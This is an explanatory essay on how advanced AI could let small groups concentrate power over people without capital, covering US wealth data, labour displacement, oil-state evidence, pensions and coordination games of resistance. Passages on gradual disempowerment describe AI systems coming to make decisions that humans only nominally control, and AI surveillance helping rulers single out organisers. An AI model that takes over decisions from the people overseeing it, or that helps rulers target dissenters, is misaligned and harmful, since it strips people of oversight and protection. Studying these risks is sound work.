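# Institutional Limits on AI-Enabled Concentration of Power over Non-Owners

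## Who are the non-owners, and what protects them now?

AI-enabled concentration of power is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence lets a small group of people take over, and keep control of, decisions that many people now share. An American payroll clerk, for example, might have a job, a vote, a rented flat and a few thousand dollars in savings, but own no shares. If AI systems came to do most of the work in her country over the next couple of decades, including hers, her vote would count as much as before. But her wage would be gone, or reduced to whatever a person can earn alongside software that runs a payroll for cents, and she would live on a payment set by other people. Her safety would then depend on whether those people had any reason to consider her interests.

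The clerk is a *non-owner*: a person who holds little or no income-producing capital and no control over advanced AI, and so lives mainly by work or by transfers such as benefits and state pensions. The *dominant group* is the people who jointly control enough AI, capital or state force to impose decisions on others. *Power concentration* is a lasting shift of important decisions to a small group that others cannot remove or overrule. By this definition, a party that wins a huge majority, passes everything it likes for four years and then loses an election has not concentrated power. An *institutional check* is a rule or body that lets someone outside the dominant group block, delay, expose or reverse its decisions. For example, a judge can quash an unlawful eviction, and an auditor can publish what a ministry would rather keep quiet.

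Other writers set a higher threshold. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, reserves "extreme" for cases that meet three conditions: AI lets one actor or a few acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is about a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. Much that would matter to the clerk could happen well below either threshold.

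### Those who own AI and those who command the state

Company owners and government officials are the two obvious candidates for the dominant group, and their power comes from different sources. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Officials control the police, the army and the tax office, and they have the power to license or confiscate what the companies own.

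Governments and AI companies each have what the other lacks, which gives them a reason to merge. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented scenario. The US government, afraid of losing a race with China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The leading company takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. A few years later, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger between the two biggest, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. The scenario is not evidence of how likely such a course is, but it illustrates how power could concentrate without the use of force.

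The two sides also have reason to fear each other. Most powerful people today stand to lose if a single small group comes to dominate, which 80,000 Hours gives as one reason for optimism. Stead and Hobbs read the recent dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of War as an early warning of how these risks could unfold. Such rivalry can help the clerk, since each side gains by exposing and blocking the other, but it can also end in a bargain that leaves her out.

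Stricter government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for executives to seize power, but 80,000 Hours concedes that it may make it easier for officials to do so. Members of the dominant group are not secure either. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, just as chief executives have needed boards and deputies. If loyal AI systems can do these people's jobs, as Stead and Hobbs suggest they might, some of today's insiders would become non-owners.

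### How much do non-owners own?

The best figures for the United States come from its central bank, which estimates every quarter how household wealth divides between richer and poorer households. These are the shares for the third quarter of 2025:

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of household wealth | Share of corporate equities and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 31.7% | about 50% |
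| Next 9% | 36.4% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 29.4% | 11.6% |
| Bottom half | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The wealth column uses the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* and *Share of Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%*, except for the middle rows, which come from Wealth in America, an unofficial site that lists the same series. For equities, the bottom half's share comes from the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, and the next 40%'s share comes from a companion series. The top two equity figures are calculated from the dollar holdings of the top 1% ($28.3 trillion) and the next 9% ($20.9 trillion).

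The richest tenth of households hold about 68% of all wealth and about 87% of equities. CBS News pointed out that the top 1% hold roughly as much wealth as the bottom 90%. The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* counts about 1.4 million households in the top 1%, each with at least $12 million, and 67.7 million in the bottom half, each with less than $264,000. Dividing each group's total wealth at the end of 2025 by its number of households gives an average of about $40 million for the top 1% and about $61,000 for the bottom half.

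For the clerk's future, the equities column matters more than the wealth column. A share is a claim on a company's profits, so if income moves from wages to profits, shares return some of it to their owners. A house saves its owner rent but pays her nothing. The bottom half of households already owns almost no shares, and the next 40% together own about a ninth. The category has no sharp boundary, and a family with a paid-off house and a small investment fund falls somewhere in the middle. Still, "non-owner" describes around half of American households if capital is defined broadly, and a good many more if it is defined strictly. Owning capital is also different from controlling AI. A dentist with $3 million in index funds would collect dividends from an automated economy but have no more say over the models than the clerk has.

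These figures are estimates because the underlying survey of families takes place only every three years, and statisticians interpolate between surveys and project forward from the last one, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. A change of a few tenths of a point therefore means little, but no plausible error would close a gap between 50% and 1%. The equity figures also cover privately held corporations, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, so they include a founder's stake in an unlisted company.

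The concentration of wealth has changed a lot over time. The top 1% held 22.5% of American wealth in 1990 and 31.9% at the end of 2025, the highest share since the series began in 1989. The economist Emmanuel Saez attributes the present rise mainly to the stock market. His colleague Thomas Piketty, using other methods, estimates the share at nearly half on the eve of the Great Depression, after which it fell for decades. Piketty told The Spokesman-Review that there is "nothing natural" about such levels and that politics can reverse them fairly quickly. That is reassuring, but the fall after 1929 happened in a country whose employers and government needed tens of millions of workers, and it is unclear how much of the reversal depended on that.

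### Five protections

Shares, then, do little for the clerk. Her protection today comes mostly from work that people like her can withhold, taxes that her government needs, officials and soldiers who can refuse an order, and votes and legal rights, all of which matter more than what she owns.

A payroll clerk has some power over her employer because the employer loses something when she stops working. Her resignation would be a nuisance, and if the whole payroll department walked out, nobody would get paid. Larger undertakings also depend on their workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours notes that whoever runs an undertaking of that size has to persuade the workforce that its purpose is good, or at least tolerable. A workforce of AI systems would not need to be persuaded.

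Taxes protect non-owners without any effort on their part. Governments are funded largely by taxes on what people earn and spend, and healthy, educated, reasonably contented people earn more, pay more and rebel less. Even a cynical finance minister therefore has a motive to fund clinics and schools. Democratic governments also have a duty to represent voters, and it is hard to tell from outside whether they fund these services out of duty or for the revenue. That would become clear only if AI companies came to supply most of the revenue, because the financial motive would then be weaker.

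Non-owners are protected when other people refuse to carry out orders against them. An order to round up protesters or close a newspaper passes through many people, any of whom may object, stall or leak it. They come from the same population as the people they would harm, and they have relatives in it. Stead and Hobbs list service in the armed forces and cooperation in government, along with labour and market power, as the things that have historically given ordinary people a stake in the structures they live under. Automating military and government jobs would remove the opportunity to refuse such orders.

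Most people would name votes and legal rights first. The clerk can help remove a government, sue a landlord and join a party. Most of the world has less protection. 80,000 Hours counts over two billion people in electoral democracies and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections. Those six billion already rely mostly on the other protections. It is encouraging that democracies rarely become full dictatorships and that mature ones almost never have coups, but that record comes entirely from states staffed by humans.

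Of the clerk's five protections, her property is the weakest. Someone with a year's rent in the bank can turn down a bad job, while someone with two months' rent will probably take it. Her property also includes her spending power, which protects her because companies try to please people who have money to spend. But that money comes from her wage, so this protection would weaken along with the first.

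Work, taxes and the ability to refuse protect non-owners because the people in charge cannot manage without large numbers of other people. No constitution created that need, and a legislature could not easily restore it if it disappeared.

### Power on paper, promises and acting together

An amateur football club shows the difference between formal and actual power. The members elect a committee, which sets the fees and picks the coach. The committee has *formal power* (de jure), which laws and offices grant. But one member owns the pitch. When he dislikes a decision, he mentions that a developer has been asking about the land, and the committee reconsiders. He has *actual power* (de facto), which rests on force, wealth or the ability to organise, regardless of the rules.

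The clerk's vote is formal power, while her ability to strike is actual power, as is a soldier's ability to refuse to leave barracks. Ordinarily the two support each other. For example, a minister obeys a court partly because officials would balk if he did not, and partly because the public might make the country ungovernable. But the clerk could keep all her legal rights and still lose her actual power. 80,000 Hours describes how this could happen, with elections still taking place while governments mostly cater to the AI companies that fund them.

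Non-owners can rely on the dominant group's promise to look after them only if it is a *credible commitment*, a promise that the group will still have reason to keep when the time comes. A homeowner who pays a builder in full in advance has only the builder's word that the roof will go on. If she pays in stages, the builder has a reason to finish the roof, because the last instalment arrives only then. Leaders who still need people's cooperation may sincerely promise that everyone will share in what AI produces. Once their power is secure, people have only the leaders' word for this, as with the builder paid in advance. 80,000 Hours argues that even well-meaning rulers would face no repercussions for backtracking whenever other people's interests became inconvenient.

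The reply is that AI could create so much wealth that a tiny fraction of it would keep everyone in comfort, and that rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to repress anyone. 80,000 Hours considers both points and does not find them especially compelling. They make a comfortable outcome easier to imagine, but they give the clerk nothing to fall back on if the rulers change their minds. She would do better to secure some way to penalize a broken promise while she still has something to bargain with.

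She cannot do that alone, and she faces a *coordination problem*, in which people would gain by acting together but each hesitates to act without the others. For example, forty tenants may live in a building with broken heating, where the landlord can evict five who withhold their rent but not thirty. All forty may go on paying because each fears being one of only a few strikers, although every one of them would join a rent strike if sure of the rest. A meeting where they see each other's raised hands can change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion of the landlord. A dominant group can therefore protect itself by keeping people from learning what others think. 80,000 Hours treats this kind of interference as one of three main routes to concentrated power, along with outright seizure and wealth. Coup plotters also face a coordination problem, and in several past coups a few battalions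 succeeded because they persuaded the other forces not to intervene.

### How much human work can AI do?

The danger to the clerk grows as AI replaces more human work, and full replacement is still hypothetical. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a system that completes well-defined research tasks of a few days' length while people set the priorities. Forecasts of further progress differ by decades. Several heads of AI companies expect human-level AI within a few years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists and,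 assuming they do, put the midpoint of the forecast at 2050. The test was whether AI could outdo a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI could pass it without being able to do a plumber's work. The institute thinks its median expert is underestimating the pace. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an older survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but gave even odds that all occupations would be automated only by 2116. Payroll work would presumably be automated well before the last occupation.

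## Why might AI weaken people who live by their work?

A payroll clerk's employer needs her work, and her government needs the taxes she pays on her wages. The argument that AI could end both needs has five steps: AI substitutes for human labour, workers' share of income falls, strikes become less effective, governments come to rely on revenue from AI companies, and rulers lose their material reason to invest in people. Any of these steps could fail even if the earlier ones hold.

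Earlier machines also replaced labour, but each did a narrow job, such as weaving cloth or doing sums. People still had to decide what the machines should do, and workers moved on to more complex tasks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI can increasingly make those decisions too, which would leave displaced workers with no obvious work to move to. The economist Daniel Susskind is less sure that substitution will go that far. He thinks people may go on preferring human teachers, artists and psychologists, as Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* Even if they do, people who have lost their wages may be unable to pay for these services.

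The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to pay for work, and the rest is the capital share. Wages can rise even as the labour share falls. Suppose a country pays workers $60 billion of its $100 billion annual income. If AI triples that income while the labour share drops to 25%, workers receive $75 billion, a quarter more than before, although their share has fallen by more than half. In a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Dorrell describes, wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough. Wages collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do and automation reaches it. They can collapse sooner if automation advances faster than the investment that would create new jobs.

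The cost of replacing strikers limits what they can win. If ten payroll clerks cost a company $600,000 a year, and software could take over within a month for $50,000, a strike would disrupt payroll for a month at most. Unions have already struck over automation with some success. Dorrell writes that American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, and settled for protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won a contract that stops studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. But ports and studios still needed these workers, so their victories are weak evidence of what more easily replaced workers could win.

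Mass unemployment would also cut government revenue just as more people needed support. By Dorrell's figures, taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% of Britain's. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects governments to respond to the shortfall by making a deal with AI companies for higher taxes on profits and capital, and expects those companies to gain a say in how governments spend the money.

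The final step is easy to overstate. A government could lose its financial reason to fund a school without gaining a reason to close it, and a minister who wants to win the next election would still have a reason to keep it open. If all five steps hold, non-owners would depend on votes, threats and goodwill much more than they do now.

### The labour market so far

Little of this has happened yet. Kulveit and colleagues put the American labour share at a long-run average of around 60% for over a century. Carvalho cites research from 2022 that found workers' share of US income at its lowest since the Great Depression. Both can be true, since a fall of a few percentage points would barely change an average over that many years. The decline Carvalho describes began long before the current generation of AI, and he attributes it to the move of manufacturing abroad, mainly to China, and to the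 assault on union power.

Employment figures bear more directly on AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 paper by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those it could most plausibly do, had fallen by 13% relative to employment in less exposed jobs. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were starting to replace workers, because junior staff often do the tasks that are easiest to hand to software.

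It is also only the first step. AI may not have caused the gap between the two groups, since employers can also cut junior hiring because credit is expensive or because they hired too many people a few years earlier. Even if AI accounts for the whole gap, the figure covers a narrow age band in certain jobs and does not measure the labour share, what unions can win or how much revenue a treasury has lost. Whether the gap spreads to older workers depends on further progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues among others, notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled after taking over half of office work, employers would still need people for the other half.

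### Three versions of the argument

One version of the argument is called the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse" that economists associate with oil and minerals. It holds that powerful people and organisations look after everyone else either because they get a return, in taxes or profits, or because they fear losing power through an election or a revolt. AI that replaces labour would remove the return. This could hurt workers even if nobody were malicious, because money goes where it earns a return, and data centres would earn more than schools.

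Proponents expect this curse to be worse than the one that afflicts oil states, because an oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries, and its rulers know that the oil will run out. They also suggest that a democracy would have reason to worry if the share of its revenue that came from AI companies approached the share that oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). In 2022, taxes on all companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies.

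Kulveit and colleagues are less concerned with who owns AI. They distinguish two ways in which people keep economies and governments more or less in line with human interests. People do this explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it implicitly, without intending to, because economies and governments need workers, taxpayers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

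Competition would then weaken both. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision loses business to one that does not, and a country that does the same falls behind its rivals. Companies that profit from the change can use the money to lobby for more of it. Eventually, no human group may hold power, since AI systems would be making the decisions that owners nominally control. People might remain comfortable while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a country that is rich by standard economic measures.

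Carvalho identifies a specific elite and presents his account as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He expects the US government to finance the leading AI companies, shield them from competition and guard their models, until the companies and the state become hard to tell apart. Businesses that have dismissed their staff and rebuilt themselves around AI would then have to pay whatever the AI companies charged. He adds a feedback loop that the other versions mostly lack. When one of Google DeepMind's programs went from matching the median entrant in coding contests to beating 85% of them, teenagers had less reason to learn to code. If enough of them give up, the same program beats a larger share of the next cohort without improving. Kulveit and colleagues mention a milder form, in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over.

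In the most extreme step of his argument, rich families leave the market altogether. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, its wages and its purchases. If it converted the factory to make robots, and the robots grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no transactions to tax. This seems implausible, because the robots would need chips, metals and electricity that few families could produce alone, and a government could still tax the land.

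The versions have different implications if AI is cheap and anybody can run it. Carvalho thinks this would reduce the power of AI companies, though elites would still stop needing workers. Proponents of the intelligence curse argument would worry less about a few rich companies but just as much about schools. For Kulveit and colleagues, little would change, since cheap AI gives every firm and ministry more reason to replace people. They would also be the least reassured by generous owners, because those who kept people in their jobs would lose out to competitors who did not.

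### Do oil states show what happens?

A *rentier state* lives on income from a resource rather than on taxes from its people's work. All three versions appeal to the importance of that work. Oil states are the closest thing to a real test of what happens when a government doesn't need it, and political scientists have argued over the results for decades.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and asked how well a country's circumstances predicted its score five years later. His main estimate was roughly:

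score = 0.25 × score five years earlier − 0.035 × oil − 0.046 × minerals + 0.92 × log of income per head − 0.018 × Muslim percentage of the population + 1.47 for an established OECD member + an adjustment for the year

The oil and minerals variables measure exports as a percentage of GDP. A country that exported as much oil as Nigeria or Kuwait did in the mid-1990s, about 45% of GDP, would therefore score around 1.5 points lower than an otherwise similar country with no oil exports. Ross also found that a new oilfield lowers the score more in a poor country. If a new field exported $10 billion of oil a year, the score of a country of 20 million people would fall by 0.93 points if its income per head were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

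Ross also found that exports of food and other farm products, which employ many more people than oil does for the same revenue, were not associated with less democracy. That fits the idea that a government behaves differently when its income depends on many workers. He then tested whether taxes explain the link between oil and less democracy, on the theory that people who pay little tax demand little say in government. When he added countries' reliance on ordinary taxes to the equation, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%, so taxation may explain part of it. Government and military spending explained less. But his tax measure combines personal and corporate taxes, so a state funded by taxes on three AI companies would look much like one funded by taxes on millions of workers.

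A more basic difficulty is that countries with a lot of oil may differ from countries without it in ways nobody has measured, such as a history of weak courts that discouraged every industry except drilling. One remedy is to compare each country with itself over time, a method called fixed effects. When Ross tried this, oil no longer had a significant effect, as he acknowledged in a footnote.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) designed their study, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, around this objection. Using data going back to 1800, they tracked countries as their resource income rose and fell. They judged that, of 53 countries that relied on resources, 8 might have suffered politically, 19 had benefited, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Across 163 countries, oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no general resource curse.

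Andersen and Ross (2014) reached a different conclusion from the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. Changes in oil states have to be compared with changes in states without oil. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil moved much further. Between 1940 and 1980, the two groups turned democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil turned democratic more than twice as often as those with it.

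Andersen and Ross think the difference is who got the money. Until producing countries nationalised their oil, mainly in the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profit, so rulers could not spend it. According to one study they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from about 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

Andersen and Ross make a convincing case for a change around 1980, but their estimates of its size vary. An extra $2,618 of oil income per head, a large but not unusual difference between countries, lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. At most, oil explains about 3% of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984. Andersen and Ross also point to other studies in which oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on existing democracies.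 Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, raise the possibility that the curse exists only in certain periods or places.

The oil record provides fairly good evidence that money from a resource helps autocrats stay in power, but little evidence that it destroys established democracies. If AI works the same way, people in today's dictatorships have more to fear from it than the clerk does. The comparison also suggests that it matters a lot whether AI profits go to governments. If the companies keep them, the situation would resemble oil before the 1970s, when a handful of foreign firms had much more power than the rulers of producing countries.

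Losing democracy and losing an income are separate harms. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income of a little over $8,000 per head. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still at 109 per thousand births. Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, and neither faced a free election. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers share resource income when they fear a revolt. If they are right, rulers could still share income with people whose work they don't need, but they might have less reason to do so if AI also makes revolts easier to spot and suppress.

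### Did Norway's institutions protect it?

Norway exports a lot of oil and has stayed one of the world's most democratic countries. When drilling began, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. The economist Steinar Holden adds that it already had a capable and largely uncorrupt civil service, a sound legal system and a press that scrutinised both. This suggests that good institutions protect people if they are in place before the money arrives. Likewise, a 2019 cross-country study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not.

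It is harder to say which feature of Norway protected it. Ross found no discernible harm in Norway, Britain or the United States, but all three were rich as well as democratic, and his estimates suggest that wealth itself reduces the harm. Botswana helps to separate the effect of wealth from that of democracy. It was poor, yet Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names it alongside Norway as a resource economy that did well where others did badly. Its mineral exports were 35% of GDP in Ross's data, the highest share of any country he listed. One poor country is limited evidence, but it counts against the view that only wealth matters.

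Venezuela is a less encouraging case, which suggests that elections can coexist with oil for a long time and still not be secure. Smith and Waldner note that oil revenue arguably financed decades of democracy there, and that democracy has since broken down.

For the clerk, the main weakness of the Norwegian example is that Norwegians never became dispensable. If oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue, about 70% comes from other sources. Norwegians also still ran the hospitals and drove the trains, and a general strike would have halted the country. Norway's institutions had to withstand a windfall, but they had the support of a population the state needed. Nobody knows how well they would work without that support. Norway does at least suggest that the order of events matters, and today's democracies, like Norway, would have courts and elections in place before the money came.

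### What about pensioners?

The best reason to doubt the whole argument is that rich democracies already support tens of millions of people whose work has little market value. Retired people get pensions, and so do many people whose disabilities keep them from working. These payments are among the hardest to cut, yet they would be the first to go if governments looked after only people who produced something. Even Carvalho, who expects elites to unwind the welfare state, writes that advanced countries cannot dismantle it today, and invites readers to imagine the political consequences of ending Social Security, the American public pension.

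Pensioners can't strike and are unlikely to revolt, so something other than a direct need for their labour must protect them. Three explanations are plausible, and automation would affect each differently.

The simplest explanation for why politicians treat pensioners with care is that pensioners are a large group and they vote. This works less well for disabled people, who are fewer and whose benefits a majority could vote to cut. A clerk who lost her job to AI would keep her vote, and many more people would be in her position. In a country of 100 adults, 60 might work, 30 live on pensions or benefits, and 10 live on capital. If AI did all the work, 90 would live on transfers and could outvote the owners nine to one.

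But the source of the money would have changed. Before automation, the 60 workers paid for most of the transfers out of their wages, which the government could tax easily. Afterwards, the 10 owners would pay for everything. They could threaten to move their capital abroad, or offer the government a smaller sum on their own terms. Carvalho cites evidence that wealthy Americans already have far more influence over policy than the middle class or the poor. Social Security has survived that influence, which suggests that votes do offer protection, but it had the help of a working majority whose taxes the government needed.

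That majority has its own reason to protect pensions, since most workers expect to grow old and any of them could become disabled. A 40-year-old who votes to cut pensions is voting to cut her own. This self-interest explains benefits for disabled people better than voting power does, but automation would weaken it more than any other motive. The owner of an AI company will grow old too, but he will never need a state pension, and he has little reason to insure himself against the risks a payroll clerk faces. The exceptions would be owners and managers who feared that AI might displace them as well.

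Shared norms might still protect people whose work is no longer needed. Most people think it wrong to let an old man starve, and many countries support people who have been unable to work since birth, though taxpayers can expect nothing from them in return. Neither self-interest nor the votes of those helped fully explain this. Automation would not directly change what people consider decent, and if AI made a country much richer, it could more easily afford such support.

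Carvalho doubts that such norms would last. A feudal lord was cruel by modern standards, but he lived among the stewards, clerks and blacksmiths who ran his estate, and custom bound him to them. Carvalho argues that owners served by machines could withdraw from everyone else and gradually stop thinking of them as fellow citizens. This is speculative but plausible. He also traces the norms to the fear of socialist revolution in industrial societies. In his account, governments built pensions and unemployment insurance to prevent revolution, and people came to regard them as rights afterwards. If that is correct, the norms have not yet been tested without the interests that produced them.

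Of the three, votes look most likely to outlast automation, provided that elections still decide who pays tax. Norms might survive for a generation or more, but relying on them alone would be rash. The insurance motive would fade as people stopped working, so timing matters. An accountant of 45 who thinks AI may take her job within ten years has the same reason to support payments to displaced workers as to support pensions. She can still strike and still pays tax, but she will have less to bargain with once the job has gone.

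## When do constitutional limits bind the powerful?

Workers who expect AI to take their jobs could use their remaining bargaining power to win a constitutional amendment that entitles every adult to an equal share of what the government collects from AI companies. Suppose that fifteen years later, a president who has little need of their work or their taxes stops the payments in two cities that voted against him. The amendment still forbids this, but whether he gets away with it depends on how judges, officials and people in the other cities respond.

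The state enforces private contracts, so a homeowner can sue a builder who takes the money and leaves the roof unfinished. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* starts from the fact that rulers' promises have no such outside enforcer, because the government itself runs the courts. King John of England accepted Magna Carta in June 1215, including a clause that let 25 barons seize his castles if he broke its terms. Within about ten weeks the pope had annulled it at John's request, and civil war followed. The barons could use their right to enforce the charter only by going to war, though the charter did eventually constrain English kings.

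The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, failed to bind the states. They required the states to supply Congress with money, but Congress had no way to punish a state that didn't pay. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) explains that each state had a reason to hold back and let the others pay. James Madison later blamed a "mistaken confidence" in the honour and good faith of the state legislatures. Congress asked for the power to levy a 5% duty on imports, but this required every state's consent, and Rhode Island blocked it. The Constitution of 1787 let the national government act directly on citizens, so it no longer had to rely on the states' goodwill.

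Rhode Island's veto also shows that a rule can be too hard to change, but a rule that is too easy to change is more dangerous for people without power. In an article featured in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, North and Weingast argue that a rule works very differently when the ruler can easily revise it than when he cannot. If the president's party could amend the payment formula by a simple majority, the two cities would have little to appeal to.

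### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) gives an influential account of how a constitution can work without an outside enforcer. In Weingast's game, a ruler governs two groups and can abuse one while leaving the other alone. The abuse fails only if both groups resist. Any group that resists suffers a loss, and a group that resists alone gains nothing in return.

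This is harder than the problem of the tenants with broken heating, who all had the same complaint. Here the ruler takes from only one group, and he may even share some of what he takes with the group he spares.

A constitution can help by marking the line at which both groups should act. Without one, people may disagree about whether a special tax on one city is fair, and nobody can predict who else will object. If everybody knows that the constitution forbids such taxes, and knows that everybody else knows it, each group has more reason to expect the other to react. A ruler who foresees this will leave both alone. Weingast calls such limits *self-enforcing* because officials respect them out of self-interest. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) applies the idea to law more generally, treating it as a shared standard that helps ordinary people coordinate to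 punish those who break it.

This example uses invented numbers to show how worried the spared group has to be before it joins the resistance. The target of abuse loses 4 in each period. Each group loses 1 by resisting, and if both resist, the abuse stops at once and for good. People discount the future by a factor of 0.9 per period, so a loss of 1 counts as 0.9 today if it comes in the next period, 0.81 if it comes in the period after that, and so on. The weights on all later periods add up to 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9.

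Let *p* be the spared group's chance of being the target in each later period. If it stands aside, it expects to lose 4*p* in each of those periods, which is equivalent to losing 4*p* × 9 = 36*p* today. If it resists alongside the target, it loses 1 today and nothing afterwards. It should therefore resist if:

36*p* > 1, or *p* > 1/36 (2.8%)

Now suppose the ruler pays the spared group 1 in each period he leaves it alone, and the group gives up that payment if it resists. Standing aside brings in 1 today. In each later period, the group gets 1 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 4 with probability *p*, an average of 1 − 5*p*. The total is 1 + 9(1 − 5*p*) = 10 − 45*p*. Resisting still costs 1 and leaves nothing to gain or lose later, so the group should resist if:

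−1 > 10 − 45*p*, or *p* > 11/45 (24.4%)

A payment equal to a quarter of the damage from abuse raises the threshold almost ninefold. If the ruler chose his target by coin toss each period, *p* would be 50%, and even a paid group would do better to resist. The ruler is safer when everyone can tell in advance who the victims will be.

Both thresholds apply only if the spared group is sure the target will resist too. The target has good reason to resist, since it would give up 1 to avoid an immediate loss of 4, but only if it expects the spared group to join it. If each group expects the other not to resist, neither will, however large *p* is. So the same losses and risks can produce either a country where rulers respect rights or one where they don't, depending on what the groups expect of each other.

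We can also infer from the numbers why equal laws might last longer, as *The logic of commitment* argues they should. If the law already lets the president set each city's payment separately, people elsewhere may see a cut in two cities as a local dispute. They have more reason to think they could be next if he has to break a rule that protects every city to make the cut.

### Students who played the game

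Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, paid several hundred students to play a version of Weingast's game in groups of one leader and two followers. The leader could take 6 from one follower, of which 3 disappeared, 2 went to the leader and 1 went to the other follower. The leader failed only if both followers challenged him, and a challenge cost money whether or not it succeeded.

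After everyone had some practice, leaders abused their power 92.5% of the time when students joined a new group every round and could not communicate. When the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds, the rate fell to 67.4%. It fell below 45% when the two followers could also signal to each other each round whether they intended to resist. The signals were not binding, and the leader could not see them.

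The spared follower's signal mattered most. When spared followers did not signal resistance, the pair jointly resisted at most 4% of the time. When both followers signalled it, the pair jointly resisted in 48% to 70% of cases. Victims have an obvious reason to fight back, so their signals are less informative than a bystander's. In the example, a public statement from a third city that is still receiving its money might help the two cities more than another protest of their own.

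Repeated play also helped the leader, because he could remember who had resisted him. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader kept up the abuse for at least six rounds. In nine of these games, the spared follower had resisted alone in the first round, and in eight of those nine the leader targeted that follower next. When Cason and Mui shuffled the followers' labels every round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted, joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

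*Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) reports a further experiment, in which the rate of successful joint resistance was 58% when followers could communicate freely and 15% when they could send only restricted messages. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015) reports the same rates of abuse and resistance whether each player was an individual or a group deciding together.

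The percentages probably mean little outside the laboratory, because students at the American university typically earned between $25 and $40 and nobody risked prison. The directions of the effects are more informative. Private conversation helped the followers, and being able to identify resisters helped the leader. Cason and Mui infer that rulers have a reason to make their subjects' conversations visible, and mention a Chinese rule that required microblog users to verify their real names before posting.

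### What does AI change?

AI's most direct effect is on *p*. A ruler with poor information has to abuse whole categories of people, such as everyone in a district or trade, and will hit some of his supporters' relatives. With AI that can search messages, payments and location records, he could single out the few people most likely to organise opposition. If a million people receive the payment and he cuts off the 2,000 most troublesome each year, an average recipient's risk is 0.2% a year, far below even the lower threshold. Someone who has never been to a political meeting would put her own risk lower still.

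Bystanders have reason to doubt the ruler's reassurance, because it is only a promise. A system that can pick out 2,000 organisers this year can pick out 200,000 expensive pensioners later, and once he no longer fears joint resistance, he has no reason to keep sparing or paying anyone. Bystanders who foresaw this would estimate *p* over their whole future rather than from this year's list, and a 2.8% risk is enough for an unpaid group to resist. But bystanders can't be relied on to show such foresight. In Cason and Mui's experiments, spared followers challenged the leader only about 10% to 30% of the time.

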